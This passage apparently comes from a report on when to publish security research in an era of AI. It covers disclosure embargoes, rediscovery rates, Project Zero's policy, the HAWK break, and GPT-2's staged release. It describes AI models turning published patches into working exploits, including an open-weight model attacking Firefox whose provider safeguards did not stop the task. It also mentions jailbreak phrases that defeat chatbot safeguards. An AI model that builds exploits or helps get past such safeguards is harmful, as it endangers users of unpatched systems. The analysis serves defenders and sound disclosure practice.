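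It also covers only the current month. If the harm started at 3 units instead of 10, with *λ* still at 0.05, the group would publish immediately, because 3 is less than 4. Less than two months later the added harm would pass 4 and keep rising, and the group could not take the paper back. So when the harm is growing, the group also needs to consider the coming months, even if publication seems safe today.

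### Models of the disclosure deadline

Arora, Telang and Xu included the speed of repair in a model published in 2008. As Landolt and colleagues summarise it, a coordinator decides how long to keep a software flaw secret, and the software's maker decides when to release a patch. In the model, the best deadline for society gives the maker enough time to write the patch, but not so much that it has no reason to hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. In the lock example, a deadline might produce the quick repair without giving burglars two months with the published method.

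In later models, people behave less helpfully. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal assumed in 2010 that a patch protects only those who install it, while its announcement helps attackers work out the flaw. In 2019 Canann added a profit-seeking attacker. In that model, disclosure helps only if unknown flaws are so cheap to find that the attacker would strike even without disclosure, and if enough users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues expect AI to push the cost of finding flaws towards zero, which would meet the first condition, but enough users would still have to install the patch.

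Their own model, from July 2026, concerns the release of an AI model rather than a single flaw. A laboratory chooses how many weeks defenders have a new AI model before attackers can get it. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a patch once there is one. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait about nine weeks for users to install it. Each side tries one step a week.

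The effect of giving the defender a head start can be calculated from the weekly success rates that Landolt and colleagues use. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about seven weeks on average to produce his own working attack, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, he needs nearly twelve weeks on average. The defender is then slightly faster on average, but the attack is still ready first in about 45% of cases.

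Landolt and colleagues found that when attackers and defenders had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders' losses almost unchanged. Giving only defenders Mythos Preview for a time brought the frequency back to 0.27, and the best head start was 24 weeks. Withholding the model from both sides worked less well than a head start because it gave defenders no advantage. In practice, Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

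The figure of 168 days is much less secure than the case for some head start. Landolt and colleagues got their weekly success rates from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. They also chose the cost of delay, picking it from the range where the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. With one flaw instead of two, the best window halves to 84 days. They say that the model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. When they varied the success rates within the panel's uncertainty, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of simulations.

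They also leave competition between laboratories for later work, and they assume that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole window. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by four to eight months, so an attacker might get a comparable model before a 168-day window closed.

Delaying an attack paper protects people mainly when defenders use the time. If researchers who have found a flaw in a lock only withhold their manuscript, the delay helps only until a burglar finds the flaw. If they also tell the lock maker, the repair can begin, and the public loses less of the research's benefit while it waits for publication.

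### How often two people find the same flaw

All these calculations depend on how soon attackers would find the same thing. Two 2017 studies tried to measure this for software flaws, and their results conflict.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied private data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for which no patch was public. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports the study's rates as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

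*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers more than 2,600 mostly serious flaws reported to software makers. Of these, 12.7% were each reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only 3.4% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Those are the corrected figures, from October 2017. In July, Herr and colleagues had put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, and as high as 23% for Android, as Naked Security reported. They then found that many of Chrome's supposed duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. They also dropped a July calculation that rediscovery of flaws the US government keeps secret might explain up to a third of all previously unknown flaws detected in use each year.

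Much of the conflict comes from what each team could see. Herr and colleagues counted second reports made between the first report and the public repair, in popular programs where many people hunt for the same flaws, often for a reward. Ablon and Bogart followed one private collection and counted a flaw as found only when it became public, so their figures would leave out a flaw that a criminal gang had also found and kept secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that their data may be unusual and don't quite answer the question that most concerns critics of secrecy. The private rate is probably too low for judging what attackers know, and the Android rate is probably too high for an obscure product.

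In the waiting rule, 5.7% a year corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.005. The highest value that the 2017 studies support comes from Android. More than 60% of rediscoveries of Android flaws came within a month of the first report, so at least 13% of the flaws were found again in that month, which gives a *λ* of roughly 0.14. Both values are below the dividing line of 0.21, so if harm grows as assumed, a group using either study would have waited for a repair.

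These rates are now out of date. In March, the Linux developer wtarreau (2026) wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the kernel's security team was seeing duplicate reports daily, which had never happened before.

Rediscoveries also come in clusters, which a constant *λ* does not capture. Herr and colleagues note that Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. A new AI model can cause such clusters because it gives thousands of people the same ability at once. So the lock group should revise its estimate of *λ* whenever a much better model comes out, even if nobody had found the flaw in the months before.

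### When news of a result gets out

Just hearing that a result exists can lead others to find it, because they learn that the search is worth the money. This happened in mathematics in September 2026.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a private capacity, had spent almost a year using AI models to study the equations of fluid flow. According to software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), they made their breakthrough on 15 August, proving that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down under a smooth outside force. They had not solved the harder Navier–Stokes problem, which includes viscosity and carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

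OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. Encouraged by this and by the performance of a new internal model, they set AI agents to work on all the open ones. When the agents solved a version of the Euler problem, the company moved its resources to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents solved that problem on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI then contacted the pair, believing that they had solved Navier–Stokes too, and learned that they hadn't and that the rumour that prompted its search was inaccurate.

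The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI learned beyond a rumour. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that after learning of the pair's work, the company concentrated on "forcing", the outside push on the fluid that other researchers had often ignored. OpenAI says that it gave its agents every official version of the problem, and that neither its researchers nor the agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

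The pair had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. According to Huxiu's *AI 正把文化变成黑暗森林* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the company added on 10 September that Codex prompts from the two months before 8 September could not have influenced the system. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the pair's work.

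Even by OpenAI's account, the rumour prompted the effort. Nobody can say how much sooner the solution came as a result, since the company might have tried the same problems within weeks anyway because of its new model. Willison estimates that the whole effort, including the other problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Few criminals could pay that, so the case is limited as evidence about attackers.

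Looking for a software flaw takes much less effort. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a security patch for discussion in August 2026. Willison quotes him as saying that his website received probes for that kind of flaw within about ten minutes. A patch is a better clue than a rumour because it shows where to look. The title of a conference paper can be nearly as helpful. If the title of the lock group's paper names the brand and mentions radio, a burglar with a good model knows what to ask the model for, so *λ* may jump on the day the conference lists its accepted papers.

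A group can reduce this risk by telling fewer people that its result exists, but secrecy has drawbacks. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment on the Navier–Stokes dispute that Willison reproduces, wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions, which would do serious long-term damage to the field. In security, a group that kept quiet would also lose the help of colleagues who could find its mistakes or work on the repair. The lock group can limit that loss by telling everything to the lock maker and a few trusted experts, and saying nothing in public until the repair is ready.

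## Embargoes while vulnerable systems are repaired

In what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, the finders of a weakness first tell whoever can repair it, then tell everyone else after an agreed, fixed period called the embargo. The door-lock group would be following this procedure if it told the lock maker about the flaw and said nothing in public until a repair was ready.

### How a disclosure deadline works

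The best-known version of the procedure comes from Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software and hardware. As Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its policy, which it last updated in July 2025, a report can go through five steps:

1. On day 0, Project Zero sends a detailed technical description to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project responsible for the product. This starts a 90-day clock.
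2. Within a week, Project Zero announces publicly that it has reported a flaw, and gives the deadline. It has done this on a trial basis since 2025.
3. If the vendor makes a repair available within the 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the repair, so that users have time to install it.
4. If the vendor needs slightly longer and commits to a repair within 14 days of the deadline, Project Zero can wait for it. The details still come out by day 120.
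5. If no repair is in sight, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90.

When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

The lock group could run this procedure alongside peer review. If it reports the flaw on 1 February and the lock maker releases new software on 1 April, the group can publish the details on 1 May. If the maker releases no repair, the deadline expires on 2 May. Either way, the embargo ends months before the conference accepts the paper in September. If the group waits for acceptance before telling the lock maker, the 90 days will start only in September, when the paper is finished but the lock is still unrepaired.

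Google's researchers adopted deadlines because letting vendors choose the publication date had worked badly. They had done so for over a decade, and many repairs took more than six months, while some never came. Since February 2015, when Project Zero introduced the 14-day extension, vendors have repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a repair. These figures come from the team's own records and have no comparison group, so vendors may have sped up partly for other reasons.

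The evidence does not show that 90 days is better than other embargo lengths. When Google (2015) defended its 90-day deadline, it cited policies of 45 days at CERT, a centre that coordinates security reports, 90 days at Yahoo, and 120 days at ZDI, which passes researchers' findings to vendors.

The early notice is meant to shorten a different delay, between when a component's maker has a repair and when the companies that build the component into their products add it. The team's head, Tim Willis, calls this the "upstream patch gap", according to CyberScoop's *Project Zero disclosure policy change puts vendors on early notice*. For example, the manufacturer of the lock's radio chip might repair its software in a week while the lock maker keeps shipping the old version. A public notice would prompt the lock maker to ask about the repair.

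The notice names the vendor and the product but leaves out technical details. Google Project Zero argues that all complex software contains flaws, so news of one more barely helps an attacker. This argument is more convincing for a phone's operating system than for a door lock, whose software may be small enough for an AI model to search all of it. The Navier–Stokes case also suggests that a rumour can be enough to start a large AI search.

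### Anand's argument against 90 days

In May 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued that the 90-day embargo had stopped protecting users. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* sets out four assumptions behind the embargo that he thinks AI has undone:

- The person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it.
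- Anyone else who finds it will take their time.
- The vendor has a comfortable head start on the repair.
- Once the repair is out, attackers need days or weeks to turn it into a working exploit.

Arguing against the first two, Anand described a flaw that let customers of an online store get goods for free. When he reported it in April, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and not reported it.

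He cited a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag as evidence against the third. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that package Linux for users. Within hours, outsiders who had independently found the same kind of flaw published details, before any of those organisations had a patch. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. By then Kim, after consulting the organisations, had also published his own working exploit, so nobody can tell whose publication helped the attackers more.

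Anand tested the fourth assumption. In 30 minutes, he used a language model to build an exploit from one of the published repairs for React, a popular tool for building websites. Such work used to take experienced people days. The exploit could only take a site offline, and he ran it against a test application on his own machine.

These few striking cases were chosen to support an argument, so they can't show how often such things happen. They also point in different directions, because duplicate discoveries are a reason to shorten the embargo before a repair, while fast exploits raise concern about the period after the repair and lead some people to conclude that researchers should withhold details for longer.

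### Whether to shorten the embargo before a repair

There were ten other reports of the online store's flaw in six weeks, or about seven a month. Even if only one finder in thirty were a thief, thieves would be finding the flaw about 0.23 times a month. Under the waiting rule, publication eventually becomes the better choice when that rate is above 0.21. Anand wants vendors to treat every critical flaw as an emergency and researchers to press for the shortest embargo they can get.

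One reply is that a shorter deadline doesn't always speed up the repair, because the vendor has the same number of engineers. Suppose the lock maker needs 60 days to write and test new software, however hard it works. Under a 90-day deadline, its customers get the repair before the details are published. Under a 14-day deadline, burglars have the details for 46 days before any repair exists.

Those 46 days are more dangerous than they used to be. Google Project Zero has long maintained that publishing a few unrepaired flaws does little harm in the short term, because turning a report into a reliable attack takes substantial further work, and the people who can do that work can usually find flaws of their own. AI models now do much of this work for people who could not do it themselves. Progress in AI therefore makes a missed deadline more harmful, even as it makes a long embargo less useful.

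Hurried repairs can also be faulty. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two leading AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, repaired six serious and complicated flaws under varied instructions. The models seldom produced a patch that closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six hard cases are weak evidence about simple flaws, and newer models may do better, but a vendor that uses a model to write the repair still needs an engineer who knows the program to check it.

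Vendors also have far more flaws to repair. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that one of Microsoft's monthly updates covered a record 622 flaws. It quotes Jen Ellis, a board member of the programme that catalogues publicly known flaws, as saying "the systems that we built are not designed to cope with this volume." Even if all 622 became emergencies, Microsoft would still have to decide which to repair first.

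The best evidence on whether vendors can keep up comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US firms that took part, using 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Mosk took the change in the US firms' figures after they got access and subtracted the change in the Chinese firms' figures over the same months, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

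Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access:

- more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones;
- repaired reported flaws as quickly as before;
- saw the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fall by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

Epoch AI (2026) independently counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced the model.

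The exploited share can fall even if attackers exploit as many flaws as before. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, and firms then publish 3,000 of which attackers exploit the same 14, the share drops by two thirds. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to 26 large firms outside China. This is still good news, because publishing so many more flaws could have helped attackers exploit more of them and apparently didn't. Mosk also found that a smaller share of the flaws were already under attack when the firms disclosed them, which is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

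The study has several limitations. Anthropic chose the firms, and the Chinese ones work under different disclosure laws. The records show when a vendor released a repair but not when anyone installed it. All 13 firms are large and had an exceptional tool, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly a volunteer project or a company that makes door locks could respond. Mosk also did not compare embargoes of different lengths. The findings support giving defenders time that they will use, but they do not show how long an embargo should be.

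A fixed number of days is therefore less useful than a deadline that changes with the evidence. Project Zero's seven-day rule already works like this for flaws that attackers are using. Syed and Khan (2026) go further in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, proposing that any important change in the evidence, the intended readers or the text should cancel earlier approvals to publish, so that a person has to decide again. Their example is a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. PHP's maintainers repaired the flaws in October 2026. Amazon's cloud business had seen attempts to exploit them before the public announcement, but was unsure whether any succeeded. Syed and Khan tested software that enforces their rule on 675 invented cases, and it decided all of them correctly. This shows that the software follows the rule, but not whether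 the rule would make anyone safer.

The lock group could adopt the idea without any software. It would agree with the lock maker on a 90-day embargo, and to reconsider its end date if a second person reports the flaw, somebody uses it in a burglary, or a new AI model makes the attack much easier.

### Whether to withhold details after a repair

The patch gap is the time between when a repair is released and when users install it. During this gap, anyone who can work out what the repair fixed can attack users who haven't updated. This is the argument for withholding details for more than 30 days, and it is strongest for products that people update slowly.

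Google Project Zero argues that the repair itself reveals the flaw. Attackers study patches and soon work out the full details, even when the vendor and finder don't publish them. Most defenders lack the resources for that much analysis, so withholding the details mainly keeps them from defenders, who use them to check that a repair works, detect attacks and decide what to update first. If a language model can produce an exploit from a patch in 30 minutes, as in Anand's test, Project Zero's argument becomes stronger, because withholding the paper hinders attackers even less.

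People in this dispute cite figures from the Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks how soon attackers exploit flaws. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, re-examined the site's data on 3,549 flaws, each paired with the date of its first known exploit. The median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018, 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share of flaws with a known exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

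The figures do not prove that AI has closed the window. They cover only flaws with a known exploit, which Mayoral-Vilches puts at under 1% of all recent flaws, so they don't show how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw. Most of the fall came before the end of 2023, when AI agents could not yet do this work. The median of zero is partly due to rounding to whole days. Mayoral-Vilches repeated the analysis with a European database, and the trend holds when exploits are dated differently. But this adds almost no independent evidence, because 99.8% of the database's records also appear in the main US catalogue.

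The method also makes exploitation in recent years look faster than it was. The data stop on 1 July 2026, when a flaw disclosed in 2025 had been public for 18 months at most. Half of the 2018 flaws took more than two years to be exploited. Any 2025 flaws that take as long are not yet in the count and will raise the median when they are added. Lbath and colleagues counted only flaws exploited within 90 days, which avoids this problem, and found a steady median of two to five days.

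The 54% also does not mean that attackers already know half of the flaws under embargo. Defenders often learn of a flaw because somebody has used it to attack them, and such flaws enter the data with a time of zero or less. A flaw that a university group found in its own laboratory was not discovered through an attack.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests at Epoch AI on the Firefox browser that show more directly how useful a published repair is to an attacker. Mozilla publishes security repairs in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the study, Mozilla describes them there as ordinary improvements.

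The testers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for repairs that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. No provider's safeguards stopped it, although the testers had presented the task as a security exercise.

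The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic offline environment and preliminary tests. An attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that, though only once. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and produced no comparable attack, but the researchers warn that a better model or better instructions might have succeeded.

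To attack the newest versions, GLM 5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published repairs, and KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla repaired the flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The experiment took place offline, so it can't show how many criminals carry out such attacks or how many users would fall victim. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

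The study still shows that someone with a freely available model can exploit a patch gap of a few days. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly, which is slower than 12 hours. The Epoch AI team is most worried about routers and phones, where updates can take weeks or months to arrive, and door locks probably raise the same concern. Keeping source code private protects software less than it used to, because AI models are getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code.

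Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a repair private until it is ready to release, shortening the time between test version and release, and not publishing several repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws. This does more than delaying a paper, because attackers can use a visible repair to find the flaw. But open-source projects work in public, and someone has to decide who may see a private repair.

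Companies have begun to sell early access to repairs. In *AI Openness*, Saini describes private clearing houses that collect flaws found by AI, develop repairs under embargo, and give them to paying or approved members before releasing them to the public. One of them, Athena, opened in June 2026 with members including the bank BNY and the network company Cisco. Saini objects that this makes the security of free software depend on subscriptions. Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because, in its experience, wider sharing under embargo leads to more leaks and slower repairs.

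Researchers deciding when to publish an attack can consider what their paper reveals beyond the repair itself. A plain description of the lock's flaw adds little once a burglar can look for the flaw by comparing the old software with the new, and the description gives landlords a reason to update. Working attack code, or a method that also opens brands without a repair, adds much more. The group could publish the description after 30 days and hold the rest until the other makers have released repairs and most doors have the new software.

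### HAWK

An embargo involving HAWK went smoothly in the summer of 2026, mainly because nobody was using the scheme. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for checking who signed a message and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers built it to withstand future quantum computers. The Hacker News reports that in May 2026 it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

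HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice would make the key much easier to recover, but they had not found one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview did. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not a lattice expert and gave mostly practical advice.

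The expected work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided for people to attack, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. The versions meant for real use also became weaker, but remained far too strong to break in practice. The estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108.

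Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. On 28 July it published a paper and working code, and announced the result on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halved the size of the hardest step in recovering a key. Doubling the scheme's parameters would have restored the lost security but made HAWK too cumbersome to compete. NIST marked HAWK as withdrawn.

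The embargo lasted between four and eight weeks, and no user had to install anything during that time. Its main benefit was that it allowed time to verify the result. Anthropic thanked the designers for helping with this, and their confirmation made the withdrawal quick and undisputed. The drawback was that other cryptographers kept studying a broken candidate for a few weeks.

Checking a finding can use up much of an embargo. The HAWK attack produces a key that anyone can test by signing a message with it. Anthropic's faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, is far too large to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

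If HAWK had been protecting bank transfers, 90 days would have been far too short, because every bank would have had to replace the scheme, not just update a program. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model breaks a system in use, but left the question open for academia, government and industry. The question became more pressing with the company's lattice papers that November.

### When the flaw is in an AI model

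*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in an AI system as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This covers both a phrase that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison and a program that leaks passwords. Project Zero's procedure suits the leaking program much better than the chatbot phrase.

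The procedure depends on a date when the repair becomes available, and for an AI model there may never be one. Suppose a phrase defeats a model's safeguards in 60 of 100 attempts, and after retraining it works in 5 of 100. The developer may call that a repair, but if the attempts are independent, someone who tries 45 times still has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. So the finder and the developer should agree at the start on a set of test requests and a success rate that will count as repaired. Otherwise they may disagree on day 90 about whether the 30 days have begun.

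Several developers may also share the flaw, since one phrase can work on many models. Any developer the researchers don't tell will still be exposed when the paper comes out. But if they tell every developer, a leak from any one of them ends the embargo, and the developers will probably finish their repairs at different times.

Even finding the right people to tell is difficult. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know the reporting channels existed. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients did not normally pass reports on, so anyone who found a flaw that affected several developers' systems had to fill in a different form for each developer.

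Their proposal, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields and others that appear only when relevant. Reporters can send the completed form to several developers, coordination centres and public registers at once, or download it and choose who gets it. Recipients told the researchers that they need more than a model's name to act. They also need to know the version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example), and where the user was, because laws differ.

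A common form would save reporters a lot of work and could let developers start their repairs on the same day. It can't make developers repair anything, or settle how rare a failure must be to count as repaired. Sending a report to more people also raises Project Zero's concern about leaks again, so a finder may prefer to tell the affected developers first and the public registers after the embargo.

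Developers cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an embargo that lasts until every copy is repaired would never end. A short embargo can still help if the developer uses it to protect the next version, and if companies that offer the current version to their customers add filters or replace it. The finder should ask the developer and these companies how long they need and set the publication date accordingly, because a longer delay would not remove the flaw from the copies people keep.

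## Staged release and publishing a result without its method

An embargo delays a whole paper, but authors can also treat its parts differently. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divide the decision into what to release, when to release it, and to whom. The door-lock group could publish its description of the flaw in May, withhold the attack code from the public until December, and send the code to other lock makers in the meantime.

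Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted to calm a dispute in which people treated research as either open or closed. They point out that most AI groups at least sometimes withhold part of what others would need to run their systems, often for practical or commercial reasons.

### What to release, when and to whom

In a companion paper, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, list the options for each choice. Authors can release a complete working system, its source code, its training data, a trained model, or only a paper that explains the idea in more or less detail. Each part helps different wrongdoers, and withholding it deprives honest readers of something, as the lock paper illustrates:

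| Part of the lock paper | Whom it helps most | What honest readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code | Burglars with no technical skill | Referees cannot repeat the attack, and lock makers cannot easily test a repair |
| Technical description | Burglars with some skill | Other lock makers cannot tell whether their products have the flaw |
| The brand, and the fact that a radio opens it | Burglars who had never thought of using a radio | Landlords do not know that they need an update |

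Once an AI model can write the attack code from the description, withholding the code protects almost nobody and still makes the referees' work harder. The group can check this by giving a current model the manuscript without the code and seeing whether it can open a lock.

Authors can set a fixed publication date, wait for an event such as another group announcing the same result, or reassess the risk at regular intervals, perhaps every two months. A fixed date lets defenders plan, but it may arrive before the repair is ready. If authors wait for an event that never happens, nobody outside the group can ever check the work. Regular review avoids both problems but makes it easy to keep postponing, so the group should write down at the start what would lead it to publish.

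Authors can choose whom to tell by approving requests one at a time, admitting people who have passed an audit, or sharing within an informal circle of groups that trust one another. An informal circle is the easiest to run, but a good researcher at an unknown university may never hear of it. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restrictions can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations, and that a laboratory might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. Vetting is also hard to do well. Whittlestone and Ovadya say that in 2019 researchers often checked applicants by searching for them on Google.

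Being generous in one choice can make up for being strict in another. If the lock group withholds its code from the public but shares it in confidence with the referees and the lock makers, the people who most need to test it still can. When the group is unsure, it should start with the narrower release, because it can widen access later but cannot take back what people have copied.

### GPT-2 in four stages

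The best-known staged release in AI began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short opening. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including fake news, impersonation and spam. The company published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version, the training code and the training data. It set no date for releasing them, but promised to discuss the decision again in six months.

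OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months. The sizes are in parameters, another name for a model's weights.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | Readers found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones |
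| November | 1.5 billion | Doubling the size had made the text only slightly more credible |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size of the model, how soon others might reproduce it, what uses the company had seen, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with outside researchers.

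By August, OpenAI had four research partners studying GPT-2. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect the text.

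OpenAI estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, while the available ones reached the low to mid 90s. If a website receives a million posts a day from people and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them, moderators get 50,000 false alarms a day.

In November OpenAI released the full model. Readers in the Cornell survey had rated its text's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one, and OpenAI said the small increase over August made it more inclined to release the model. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers could also use the full model to improve detectors. Other groups had already released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little. OpenAI said it completed the last stage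 mainly to give the field an example of a whole staged release.

The February decision had divided researchers. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recalls that some thought it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, made the most detailed criticisms that month:

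- OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment of any of them.
- It had given a few journalists the full model before it gave academics access, so the public got alarming headlines that nobody independent could check.
- It had called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. No company could repair people's willingness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had named no date for full release.
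- Powerful organisations could rebuild the model anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep it from people studying the risks.

OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2, but defended withholding the model because it expected this to limit how many did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, supported the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

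The EFF was right that others could rebuild the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling rebuilt it that month. From then on, the delay can't have stopped anyone determined. But by then OpenAI had met some of the other objections by setting out a plan for further releases and having academics test the full model.

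It is harder to say whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. Misuse might have seemed rare because the delay worked, because GPT-2 was not very useful to propagandists, or because nobody noticed it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI's assessment of the final stage also has a weakness. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the August version, which OpenAI had itself released, but 0.84 points above the May version. Small stages can add up just as small papers can, so anyone deciding on a release should also compare it with what was public before the first stage.

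*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, because outside testers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how a staged release can fail between stages. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. A group planning a staged release should therefore ask, before the first stage, what would happen if the rest came out the next week.

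### Restricted access to the toxin-screening data

Some details remain dangerous no matter how long publication is delayed, but other scientists still need them to check the work. Microsoft researchers and colleagues faced this problem with a study of the software that DNA companies use to screen orders for custom-made DNA. The software looks for sequences that could produce toxins or dangerous pathogens. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this screening a key choke point, because a harmful design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

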